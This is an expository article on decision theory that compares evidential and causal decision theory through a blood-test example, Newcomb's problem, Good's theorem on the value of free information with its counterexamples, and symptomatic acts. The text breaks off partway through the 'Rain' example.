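# The value of information when a choice is itself evidence

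## Three reasons for an act: its effects, the news it brings and what it lets one learn

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between acts when it is unsure how they will turn out. Usually the reason for an act is that it will do some good. But an act can also be welcome as a sign that things are already going well, and it can be worth taking because the agent will learn something it can use later. An ordinary medical test can involve all three reasons.

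Suppose a woman is wondering whether to have a blood test for a disease. Whether she has the disease is a hidden fact, meaning something already settled that she does not know and that the test cannot change. Treatment helps a great deal if she is ill and does some harm if she is not. Being healthy and untreated is worth 100 to her, being healthy and treated 80, being ill and treated 70, and being ill and untreated 0. Her credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that she is ill is 0.2.

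If she skips the test, she has to decide about the treatment without knowing whether she is ill. Going without treatment has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, and taking it has 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78, so she would go without. If she has the test, and it is accurate, she will take the treatment only if she is ill, which gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94. The difference of 14 points is the value of information, which is how much the expected value of her choice rises when she can learn something first. The test has this value because it lets her match the treatment to her condition, not because it improves her health directly. If there were no treatment, or if she had firmly decided to refuse it, the value of information would be zero.

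The test also has direct effects. The needle hurts a little, and the clinic may charge a fee. By informing her, the test also causes her to choose a better treatment, but this effect should be considered separately because it works only through a later choice. The calculation above left out direct effects and so assumed free evidence, meaning evidence that requires no money or time to get, uses up no other opportunity and changes no payoff. According to Good's theorem, under certain assumptions, choosing after getting free evidence is never worse in expectation than choosing without it.

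The news value of an act is how good one would expect the outcome to be after learning that the agent performs it. Suppose the woman's sister hears that she is having the test, but not the result. The sister may well be alarmed, since people who have such tests often have something wrong with them. The test can therefore have a low news value even though it is useful and harms nobody.

### One difference between two theories

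Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that, taken as news, indicates the best expected outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to bring about the best outcome, with credences in what the act cannot affect held fixed. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a common notation. Slightly shortened, it comes to this:

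EDT: V(A) = Σ_K c(K | A) × v(A, K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K c(K) × v(A, K)

Here A is an act and K is a hidden state, meaning one complete way the facts outside the agent's influence might be. Σ_K means that the product is calculated for each possible K and the results are added. v(A, K) is how good the agent expects things to be if she does A and K is the case, including everything A might cause. c(K) is her credence in K, and c(K | A) is her credence in K given that she does A. V(A) is therefore the news value of the act, and U(A) is its expected causal value, which philosophers usually call its utility.

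The formulas differ only in the weights. Gallow explains why this difference matters in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. Supposing that one does A can change one's expectations both about what A will cause and about what the world was already like. Both formulas account for the first change, inside v(A, K), but only the EDT formula accounts for the second.

K must cover only what the act cannot change. A student who treats "I will pass the exam" as a fixed state will conclude that studying is wasted effort, because it is a nuisance whether she is going to pass or fail. Neither theory justifies this mistake. Whether she passes depends partly on whether she studies, so it belongs among the effects of studying.

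The several versions of CDT differ mainly in how they define what K contains and what it means for an outcome to depend on an act. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, traces the version used here to the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, and proves that it agrees with its main rivals under fairly ordinary assumptions. In the standard problem cases, the same choice is rational under all of them.

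### Newcomb's problem

In everyday choices the two formulas nearly always pick the same act. The standard exception is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

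| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Assume that the agent cares about nothing but money, and twice as much about twice as much of it. On the supposition that she takes one box, her credence that it is full is 0.99; on the supposition that she takes both, it is 0.01. EDT then gives

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

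V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and one box wins easily. For CDT, let q be her credence that the opaque box is full, whatever it happens to be. Then

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

and taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of q.

The value of q depends on what the agent expects to do, since an agent who expects to take both boxes should also expect the opaque one to be empty. Gallow works out what follows from this in a variant of the problem. In the present version, if b is her credence that she will take both boxes, then q = 0.99 − 0.98b. As b rises, the expected payoffs of both acts fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays at $1,000. EDT gets a different answer because it compares the $990,000 expected from taking one box when the agent is sure she will take one (b = 0) with the $11,000 expected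 from taking both when she is sure she will take both (b = 1).

The predictor does not have to be nearly this accurate. With these prizes, EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

### What each side has to say for itself

The case for taking one box starts from the track record. Nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. The agent wants money and can choose which group to join. Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT but state its basic idea sympathetically. They say that someone working out how well she would do by performing A should look only at the possibilities in which she performs A, and the probability of a full box in those possibilities is c(K | A). Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its classic form, thought there was no real difference between preferring an act as news and preferring it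 as an act, because "you make the news", as Gallow quotes him.

The case for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the money is already in the opaque box or already absent. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, presents a version of the argument that goes back to Nozick. In it, the agent has a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay better. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent can therefore follow this advice without waiting for the signal, or even having such a friend.

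Defenders of CDT attribute the track record to the one-boxers' luck in what the predictor offered them. The one-boxers could take either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. The same chapter compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, although upgrading doesn't make anyone rich.

The best-known complaint against EDT comes from Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, which first appeared in 1981. Lewis charged that the theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". The one-boxer gives up $1,000 to receive a good sign about a matter she cannot control. Lewis likened her to an ostrich, a comparison Stalnaker (1980) had already used in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972. Stalnaker remarked that only an ostrich would count the evidence an act provides as any sort of reason to perform it. He described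 such an agent as acting to change the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same.

The charge of managing the news probably proves less than Lewis hoped if Newcomb's problem is the only example. A convinced one-boxer does not accept that her policy is irrational, so the charge mostly restates the disagreement. Isaacs and Levinstein add that other theories recommend taking one box for reasons unconnected with news. Functional decision theory, for instance, evaluates the output of the agent's whole decision procedure, and counts the predictor's forecast among the things that depend on that output. Taking one box therefore does not show that someone is managing the news. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich treats the dispute as one about motives. He asks whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether a strong correlation with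 something desirable is motive enough. One stylised example seems unlikely to settle that question.

### Two ways an act can inform

The woman can learn about her health both from the result of the blood test and from the fact that she asked for it. If mostly people with symptoms ask for the test, her asking is already some evidence that she is ill, and it would remain so even if the laboratory lost the sample.

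These two kinds of information enter the formulas in different places. The result is useful because it guides the later choice of treatment, so its benefit is part of v(A, K), which the two theories share. The evidence that asking provides appears in the difference between c(K | A) and c(K), which affects the value of an act in EDT but not in CDT. Before the result comes in, she cannot expect it to be good or bad news on balance. If her credence that she is ill is 0.2, an accurate test has a 0.2 chance of raising it to 1 and a 0.8 chance of lowering it to 0, so the average is still 0.2. The fact that she asks, however, can be bad news on balance.

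To see the two pull apart, suppose that people tend to ask for the test when they feel slightly unwell in a way they can't put a finger on. The woman's credence that she is ill is 0.5 on the supposition that she asks and 0.1 on the supposition that she does not. (If she thinks there is a one in four chance that she will ask, this fits her overall credence of 0.2.) The value of each outcome is as before, and so is her plan to go untreated if she has no test. Then

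V(ask) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85, and V(don't ask) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

U(ask) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94, and U(don't ask) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

EDT favours avoiding a free, accurate test even though the test is worth having at either level of risk. For someone whose credence in illness is 0.5, the best choice without the test is to take the treatment, which is worth 75, and the test raises that to 85. For someone whose credence is 0.1, the test raises the value from 90 to 97. But EDT compares the 85 for a tested person, who is probably in worse health, with the 90 for an untested person, who is probably in better health.

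Defenders of EDT have a good reply to this story. Most patients know how they feel. Once the woman has taken her own unease into account, she learns nothing more about her health from asking for the test, so c(K | A) equals c(K), and EDT agrees that she should ask. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the inner "tickle" that is supposed to carry all the evidence. Gallow gives three reasons why it need not always work. People do not always have access to their own beliefs and desires; even if they do, they may not know how these lead to a choice; and someone may choose without reflecting at all, in which case EDT can still be used to judge the choice. Even so, the reply narrows the dispute, because an act is a problem for EDT only if it still carries news about a hidden fact after the agent has considered everything else she knows.

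Some such acts also produce a result that the agent can use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits Nielsen (2024) with showing that only CDT respects the value of information, which suggests that the problem is not limited to blood tests. One question is when the value of what an act would let one learn supports taking it, if taking it is already evidence about what one hopes to learn. Another is whether that evidence, when unwelcome, is a reason not to act or only bad news about something that not acting would not change.

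## Why free information is normally worth having

In the blood-test story, an accurate test raised the expected value of the woman's choice from 80 to 94. Good's theorem covers free evidence of any quality, including evidence that often misleads. If the evidence might give the agent reason to choose differently, she can expect to do better by looking at it first than by choosing at once.

The statistician I. J. Good published his proof in 1967, in a three-page note called *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He was replying to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that view, a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and perhaps a different one given that fact and many others. Both probabilities are correct, so Ayer asked why anyone should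 prefer the one based on more evidence. Good answered that a gambler who uses the fuller evidence can expect to win more.

Others reached this result before Good, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Good acknowledged a debt to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Leonard Savage had already proved the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a very similar argument in 1931, about an agent who makes a long series of bets. Ramsey made the point even earlier in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a manuscript from the 1920s that was published decades after his death. He showed that finding out whether a proposition is true brings an expected gain unless the proposition is irrelevant to the matter at hand.

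### A tip on a horse

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a bet on a racehorse called Red Rum. The bet wins $1 if he wins and loses $1 if he doesn't. Before deciding whether to bet, the agent can listen to a tipster for free. The paper leaves the tipster's reliability open, so suppose that he forecasts a win half the time, and that Red Rum's chance of winning is 0.7 after that forecast and 0.1 after a forecast of defeat. The agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

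Before she hears anything, her credence that Red Rum will win is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. Betting without listening is therefore worth 0.4 × $1 − 0.6 × $1 = −$0.20, and not betting is worth $0. If she listens and the tipster forecasts a win, the bet is worth 0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1 = $0.40, and she takes it. If he forecasts defeat, the bet is worth −$0.80, and she doesn't bet.

| | Tipster forecasts a win | Tipster forecasts defeat | Average |
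|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | $0.40 | −$0.80 | −$0.20 |
| Don't bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Listen, then choose | $0.40 | $0 | $0.20 |

An agent who chooses without hearing the forecast must make the same choice, "bet" or "don't bet", for both columns, and the better choice averages $0. If she listens first, she can pick the better entry in each column and average $0.20. If the tipster were so unreliable that Red Rum's chance was 0.45 after one forecast and 0.35 after the other, she would decline the bet whatever he said, so listening would neither help nor harm her.

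All this is true only in expectation. With the better tipster, there is a 15% chance that she will bet on his advice and lose a dollar she would otherwise have kept. Even true information can leave someone worse off. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Without more information, she stays in, because going out is worth only 7 on average. If she learns that it isn't raining, she goes out, since that is now worth 10 on average. If it is windy, she gets 6 and would have been better off not knowing. But finding out whether it is raining before she chooses has an expected value of 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8, or about 9.3, compared with 8 for choosing at once.

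### The proof

The general argument follows the same pattern as the table. Let E be one of the possible results of looking, and c(E) the agent's credence that she will get it. A, K and v(A, K) have the same meanings as in the formula for CDT. Once she has learned E, the value of act A is

U(A | E) = Σ_K c(K | E) × v(A, K)

Her present credence in each state is the average of the credences she might have after looking: c(K) = Σ_E c(E) × c(K | E). The present value of an act is therefore an average too:

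U(A) = Σ_E c(E) × U(A | E)

If she chooses now, she picks the act for which this average is highest. If she looks first, she picks the best act for each result, and the average comes afterwards. Writing max_A for the highest value that any available act achieves, the two options are worth

choosing now: max_A Σ_E c(E) × U(A | E)

choosing after learning: Σ_E c(E) × max_A U(A | E)

If an agent chooses now, she gets the expected value of the act that is best on average. If she learns first, she can choose the best act for each result, and her expected value is the average of those best values. This is never lower. Suppose she would choose act B now. B is still available whatever result she gets, so the best act given that result is at least as good as B. Learning first is therefore at least as good on average, and it is strictly better if some result she thinks possible would make another act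 strictly better than B.

Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize total national income. It can impose one tax system on the whole country, or impose in each state whichever system produces the highest income there. No single system can produce more total income than the state-by-state scheme, because it cannot produce more in any state.

Ramsey made the same point with a curve. Suppose we plot the value of the best available act against the agent's credence that Red Rum will win. The curve stays at $0 up to a credence of 0.5, where betting starts to pay, and then climbs steadily to $1. The tip moves her credence from 0.4 to either 0.1 or 0.7. At 0.4, a straight line joining the points on the curve at 0.1 and 0.7 is at $0.20, while the curve is at $0. The $0.20 gap is the value of the tip. Such a curve can bend upwards but never downwards, so the gap cannot be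 negative.

### What the proof takes for granted

The mathematics is simple, but it represents a real choice only if certain assumptions hold. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms spells out several of them and gives examples of how they might fail.

- The possible lessons exclude one another, and one of them must be true. A set of propositions like this is called a partition.
- The agent updates by conditioning, which means that after learning E her credence in K becomes c(K | E). Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him condition on the opposite of what he observes.
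- She will maximise expected utility when she comes to choose, and she knows this now. A compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act has no use for evidence.
- Learning changes no payoff, and it leaves the relevant facts and the available acts as they were. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello is sure that a match is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check.
- The decision to look is not itself evidence about the states. This fails, for example, if a predictor filled or emptied a box after forecasting whether the agent would look inside.

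Some of these assumptions can be weakened. People often learn things they could not put into a sentence. For example, a glimpse in poor light might make someone fairly confident that a cloth is green. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases: experience directly changes a person's credences in some propositions, and the rest adjust to fit. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves that Good's result still holds for an agent who updates by this rule.

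Skyrms assumes even less about the learning, requiring only that the agent trust the coming change in her credences. For example, supposing that her later credence in a proposition will be 0.7, her present credence in it should be 0.7. Ulysses does not trust the sirens' song in this way. He expects it to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but even supposing that it does, he now thinks they are dangerous, so he is right to avoid hearing it while he is free to steer.

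The theorem also compares choosing now with looking at free evidence and then actually choosing. Skyrms points out that an agent who could always delay her decision to get one more piece of free evidence, and always did, would never act. The theorem may therefore justify each delay on its own without justifying the whole series.

### The theorem in causal decision theory

Good's proof uses Savage's version of expected utility, which, like CDT, weights the states the same way whichever act the agent is considering. Skyrms argues that the theorem therefore also holds for CDT.

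This is straightforward when the act and the state together determine the outcome. When the outcome still depends partly on chance, v(A, K) is an average over possible consequences, and Skyrms adds two conditions. The first is that, given the act and the state, learning E doesn't change how good any consequence would be, which is one way to make precise the idea that the evidence is free. The second is that, given the act and the state, learning E doesn't change the probability of any consequence. Skyrms thinks the second condition will hold if the states are specified properly. If K includes everything that affects how well a treatment works, a patient can learn from a blood test which K she is in, but nothing more about what the treatment would do for her in that state.

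In EDT the weights can vary from one act to another, and Skyrms notes that the theorem then fails. Pettigrew explains a more exact result, which Michael Nielsen proved in 2024, about theories that evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it. The theorem holds in such a theory only if the supposition works one possible world at a time, moving the credence in each world to worlds where she performs the act, in proportions that depend only on the act and the original world. Certain forms of CDT work like this. EDT instead removes every world where she does not perform the act and scales up the rest, so how much credence a remaining world gains depends on her credences in all the others.

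In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz doubts the proof even for CDT. He accepts that the average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the average, but questions whether the average of the maxima is always the value of looking. Looking is an act, and a decision theory already has a formula for evaluating acts. Good's proof instead averages the values of the agent's best choices after each result, weighted by her present credence in that result. Schwarz calls this a "hand-wavy shortcut", and he finds Skyrms's argument for CDT hand-wavy too.

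Schwarz then works out what a sound proof would require. Each result must be equally likely whether she looks or chooses any particular act without looking. In normal cases, roughly, an act must also be as likely to bring her any given amount of good after she learns a result E as it would be if E were true and she had not learned it.

The proof can also undervalue choosing now. In one of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes the agent will take when nothing favours either, and has put $1 in that box. The agent has no idea which box it is, so CDT values each at 50 cents, and the proof assigns that value to choosing now. But if she chooses now, she can be confident of getting the dollar, because it is in the box she will take. Now someone offers her a note that names the box with the money and is 90% likely to be right. If she reads it, she will follow it, and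 her expected winnings will fall from $1 to 90 cents.

None of this affects the tip on Red Rum, as long as the tipster would have made the same forecast whether or not she listened. Schwarz objects to treating the theorem as a general truth about rational choice. Nielsen's result does not seem to answer this objection, because Pettigrew's statement of it again uses the agent's present credences in the results as the weights.

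### When ignorance is better

Free information can be unwelcome for reasons unrelated to what the agent's own acts reveal. In a case Schwarz adapts from Bradley and Steele, someone is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and prefers the novel for its suspense. She could first read a summary that names the villain, but she would then prefer the biography, so she is better off choosing without reading it.

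The obvious explanation is that the summary changes a payoff by spoiling the novel. Schwarz adds that what she learns is hard to describe. Her enjoyment does not depend on who the villain is, so conditioning on "the butler did it" leaves the novel as attractive as before. Her knowing who did it spoils the novel. If the lesson includes the fact that she knows this, the possible lessons no longer form a partition, because none of them is true if she doesn't read the summary. He thinks the same difficulty arises in every realistic case of learning, although it probably makes no practical difference in most.

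Ahmed and Salow discuss a stranger case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A clock has no markings, and its single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can narrow the position down only to three neighbouring numbers. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. She can bet that the number is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins.

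Before she looks, each bet has a 50% chance of winning and an expected value of −10 cents, so she buys neither. Suppose she looks and the hand is at 53. Two of the three remaining numbers are even, so her credence in "even" rises to 2/3. The bet on "even" now has an expected value of about 7 cents, so she buys it and loses. If the hand is at an even number, she buys the bet on "odd" and loses. She can work this out in advance, so she should not look.

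The proof does not apply because the lessons overlap. When the hand is at 53, both "52, 53 or 54" and "53, 54 or 55" are true. Pettigrew reports a result by the economist John Geanakoplos that the theorem still holds with some overlap if three conditions are met: the lessons are always true, the agent never learns something without also learning that she has learned it, and whenever two lessons overlap, one contains the other. The clock example does not meet the last two conditions.

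One objection is that she could work backwards. If she learns that the hand is at 52, 53 or 54, and she would learn exactly that only if it were at 53, she should conclude that it is at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that she has this evidence but cannot tell that it is exactly what she has, because she is no better at identifying the limits of what she saw than at identifying the hand's position. They admit that this is controversial. Another objection is that a glance would leave her most confident in the middle number. If she gave it a credence of 0.8, she would buy the right bet and the problem would disappear. But if she gives each neighbouring number more than 0.25, the problem returns at a suitable price for the bets. It is unclear whether real eyesight ever works like this, but for Ahmed and Salow it is enough that a supposed platitude should not depend on whether it does.

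The last example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone will draw a number from 1 to 100 in a fair lottery. An agent may face either a choice between gambles 1 and 2 or a choice between gambles 3 and 4. The table gives her resulting wealth in millions of dollars.

| | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
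| Gamble 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, since both will probably leave them with nothing and gamble 1 pays far more if they win. Most also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, since gamble 4 guarantees a million. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because the two choices differ only in what happens if the number is above 11, and in that range the two gambles in each choice pay the same amount. Some decision theorists nevertheless consider having both preferences to be reasonable caution.

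Suppose an agent with these preferences can find out whether the number is above 11. If it is, her choice makes no difference. If it isn't, gambles 1 and 3 are the same, and so are gambles 2 and 4. She would then either try for the 5 million, and so pick gamble 3 over gamble 4, or take the safe million, and so pick gamble 2 over gamble 1. Either way, she would reverse one of her current preferences, so she would rather not know when choosing between that pair of gambles.

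This assumes sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what she will choose later and picks the best first step given that prediction. An agent who could commit herself to gamble 4 would lose nothing by getting the information. Ahmed and Salow note that the philosopher Edward McClennen denies that rational agents must use sophisticated choice.

Defenders of expected utility often reply that a bookmaker could charge such an agent $1 to withhold the information, and that her willingness to pay shows that her preferences are irrational. Others answer that gamble 4 was never really available to her for free, given what she would have done after learning. Ahmed and Salow don't take sides. They claim that it is no more obvious that free information is worth having than that Allais's preferences are irrational.

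### Making an act depend on the answer

Instead of "look before you leap", Ahmed and Salow defend what they call Conditionality, the principle that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely.

Suppose an agent has to bet on heads or tails for the next toss of a coin, and she can make her bet depend on whether it will rain tomorrow. She then has four plans to choose from: heads whatever the weather, tails whatever the weather, heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, or the other way round. The first two are the bets she already had, so the best of the four plans cannot be worse than the better of those bets. This argument requires only that she can rank her options consistently. It doesn't depend on any assumption about how people learn, and Allais's preferences are compatible with it.

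The main difference from advice to look first is that the person choosing never has to learn the answer. Ahmed and Salow imagine a computer that detects what the coin is made of and places the bet accordingly, without telling the bettor anything. The woman with the blood test could likewise ask her doctor to treat her only if the result is positive, and never to tell her what it was. If she doesn't mind not knowing, this is worth the same 94 as hearing the result and deciding for herself.

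Looking first is one way to achieve this dependence if two further conditions hold. The observation must completely answer a question she could have specified beforehand, and choosing after she learns the answer must lead to the same outcome as choosing the best plan in advance.

The clock does not meet the first of these requirements. Looking makes her bet depend on the position of the hand, but in the wrong way, since she bets on "even" exactly when the number is odd and so loses 60 cents every time. If a machine could read the clock and bet for her, she would tell it to bet on "odd" when the number is odd and on "even" when it is even, and she would make 40 cents every time.

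In Allais's lottery, the observation fully answers whether the number is above 11. If she could fix in advance how her gamble should depend on the answer, she would choose gamble 4 over gamble 3 in either case and lose nothing. The problem is that she may abandon this plan if she learns the answer first. The crime novel example has the same problem. A friend who knew the plot could give her one book or the other depending on who the villain was, without revealing it, and she would ask for the novel in every case.

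Conditionality shares one limitation with Good's theorem. The argument for Conditionality compares two lists of plans while holding the agent's credences fixed. If accepting the longer list were evidence about something hidden from her, the comparison would not settle whether she should accept it.

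## When performing the act is the only clue

Some acts have no result to observe. An agent who presses a button that does nothing can learn only that she pressed it, but even from this she may learn something about herself. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, calls an act symptomatic if it is evidence for a state that it has no tendency to cause, and he shows that the usual argument for making free observations can fail when such acts are involved. It helps to ask first what a symptomatic act is worth when there is nothing else to observe.

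### Two buttons and a guess

In this artificial example, some people have a harmless genetic condition, G. An agent must press one of two buttons, A or B. The buttons do nothing, but G somehow makes people more likely to press A. G is present in 90% of people who press A and 40% of those who press B. After pressing a button, the agent guesses whether she has G and wins $100 if she is right. She knows all this and cares only about the money. She has also taken into account every inclination she can feel, so the tickle defence does not help.

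The two theories agree about what she should believe afterwards. If she presses A, her credence in G will be 0.9 and she will guess that she has it. If she presses B, her credence will be 0.4 and she will guess that she doesn't. Huttegger (2023) points out in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Lewis's version of CDT also allows acts to provide evidence about states.

EDT gives

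V(A) = 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $0 = $90

V(B) = 0.4 × $0 + 0.6 × $100 = $60

so she should press A. For CDT, let g be her current credence that she has G. Then

U(A) = g × $100

U(B) = (1 − g) × $100

Suppose she could guess without pressing anything. Guessing that she has G would be worth $100g, and guessing that she doesn't would be worth $100(1 − g). CDT assigns the same two values to pressing the buttons, so pressing the better one is worth exactly as much as the best guess she could make now. The act adds no value of information, and pressing A only makes her guess "G" later.

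To check this, suppose she must write down her guess and seal it in an envelope as she presses the button. Under CDT, it no longer matters which button she presses, because she can write down the better guess with either. Under EDT, pressing A with "G" in the envelope is worth $90, and pressing B with "not G" in it is worth $60. These values are the same as before, so being able to guess afterwards was worth nothing even to an evidentialist. A's $30 lead is entirely news value. Pressing A indicates that her condition is one she can guess with 90% confidence, while pressing B indicates that it is one she can guess with only 60%.

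### Why the causal answer depends on what she expects to do

CDT does not recommend either button until we know g, and g depends on which button she expects to press. Let p be her credence that she will press A. Then

g = 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p

A is better than B when g is above 0.5, which means when p is above 0.2.

| Credence that she will press A | Credence that she has G | U(A) | U(B) |
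|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | $40 | $60 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | $45 | $55 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | $50 | $50 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | $70 | $30 |
| 1 | 0.90 | $90 | $10 |

Suppose she starts with p at 0.3. Her credence in G is then 0.55, so A is worth $55 and B $45. When she notices this, she becomes more confident that she will press A. That raises her credence in G and makes A look better still, until she is sure of pressing A and values it at $90. If she starts with p at 0.1, the same process makes her sure of pressing B, which she ends up valuing at $60. Philosophers call an act ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as every alternative when one supposes one has decided on it. Both buttons are ratifiable, and a small difference in the starting value of p can determine which one she presses.

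Skyrms discusses a case with the opposite pattern. A mean demon who is good at predicting people has put money in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to take. The more the agent leans towards one box, the better the other looks, so she may never settle on either. In the button case, the agent will settle easily enough, though an evidentialist may object that she could settle on the wrong button. Someone who starts at 0.1 and ends up pressing B expects $60, while someone who starts at 0.3 and ends up pressing A expects $90.

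The causalist can accept these figures. In her view, the first person's leaning towards B was evidence of lacking G, and it made sense to act on that evidence. A stranger who knew only how likely the first person was to press each button would have the same credence in G. Here an agent's forecast of her own choice helps to decide what she ought to choose. This may seem odd, but the forecast matters only because it is evidence about her condition, and any other evidence about her condition would matter in the same way.

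Skyrms holds that she cannot expect deliberation to bring good news on balance, just as she cannot expect the blood test to. This rules out pressing A in order to become more confident about her condition, along with any other strategy of deliberation "designed to generate good news". If she is certain that she will press A, she knows that her credence in G will end up at 0.9, so it should be 0.9 now, and pressing the button will teach her nothing. If instead p is 0.6, her credence may end up at 0.9 or at 0.4, and the average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is her current credence.

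Her act can be informative to someone else, though. Imagine a bystander who has the same credences and can also win $100 by guessing her condition. If p is 0.6 and he guesses without watching, he should say "G", which is worth $70. If he watches first, he will say "G" after A and "not G" after B, which is worth 0.6 × $90 + 0.4 × $60 = $78, so the value of information from watching is $8. He doesn't choose what he sees, and it depends partly on her condition. When she compares the buttons, each one can give her only one message, which she knows in advance.

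### A test that can come out either way

Compare an ordinary genetic test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the person has G. Taking it is not evidence about her condition. If she takes it in place of pressing a button and follows the result, she can expect

g × 0.9 × $100 + (1 − g) × 0.9 × $100 = $90

This is the same under both theories, because her credence in G on the supposition that she takes the test is still g. If g is 0.5, the best guess without the test is worth $50, so the value of information is $40. If g is 0.7, the value of information is $20. If g is 0.9, it is $0, because she would already guess right 90% of the time.

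EDT thus assigns $90 both to the test and to pressing A, although they would affect her guess very differently. The test leads her to the right guess 90% of the time whether or not she has G, because its result varies with her condition even though her decision to take it stays the same. After pressing A, she guesses "G" whatever her condition, so she is always right if she has G and always wrong if she doesn't.

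If the test costs $1, an evidentialist will skip it and press A. But a causalist whose credence in G is 0.7 would pay up to $20 for the test, because she values pressing A at only $70.

### The better record of people who press A

The evidentialist can appeal to the track record, as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. People who press A guess right 90% of the time, and people who press B only 60% of the time. Isaacs and Levinstein call this a "Why ain'cha rich?" defence.

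The causalist answers that the people who pressed A had a condition that was easier to guess. Take 1,000 people, of whom 600 press A and 400 press B. If the percentages hold exactly, 540 of the first group have G and so do 160 of the second. The first group guesses "G" and 540 win, while the second guesses "not G" and 240 win. If everyone in the second group had instead pressed A and then guessed "G", with their genes unchanged, only 160 would have won, and their success rate would have fallen from 60% to 40%.

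The same figures show who benefits from knowing which button they pressed. If nobody could remember, everyone should guess "G", since 700 of the 1,000 people have it, and 700 would win. If everyone remembers, 780 win. The 80 extra winners all pressed B, because those who pressed A would have guessed "G" anyway. So in this population, A has the higher news value, but the useful information comes from having pressed B.

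An evidentialist can reply that the agent is not one of the 400 wondering what would have happened if they had switched, because she has yet to press a button, and that if she presses A, she should expect to be among the 600. This fairly describes what the agent will believe, but the causalist denies that it is a reason to press A, since her condition will be the same whichever button she presses. As in Newcomb's problem, we cannot tell from the success rates alone which comparison should guide her. They do show that A's better record is no evidence that pressing A makes anyone a better guesser.

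Button A is better for people who have G and B is better for those who don't, so the better choice depends on the hidden fact. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, taking both boxes is better either way. A causalist can therefore reasonably press A. She denies only that the 90% success rate among people who press A is a reason to press it.

### Rain

In the button example, there is clearly nothing to observe. Mistakes are easier to make when an act does produce an observation but the observation is irrelevant, as in a case Schwarz calls Rain.

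An agent will choose between a black box and a white box. Before choosing, she may look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already forecast whether she will look. If it forecast that she would, it put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If it forecast that she wouldn't, it put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. Her credence that it forecast she would look is 0.5.

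If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor expected it, and she will take the black box. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box. CDT therefore gives

U(look) = 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

U(don't look) = 0.5 × $2 = $1

and she should not look. Schwarz leaves EDT's verdict aside, but it is easy to work out. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever people do. Then

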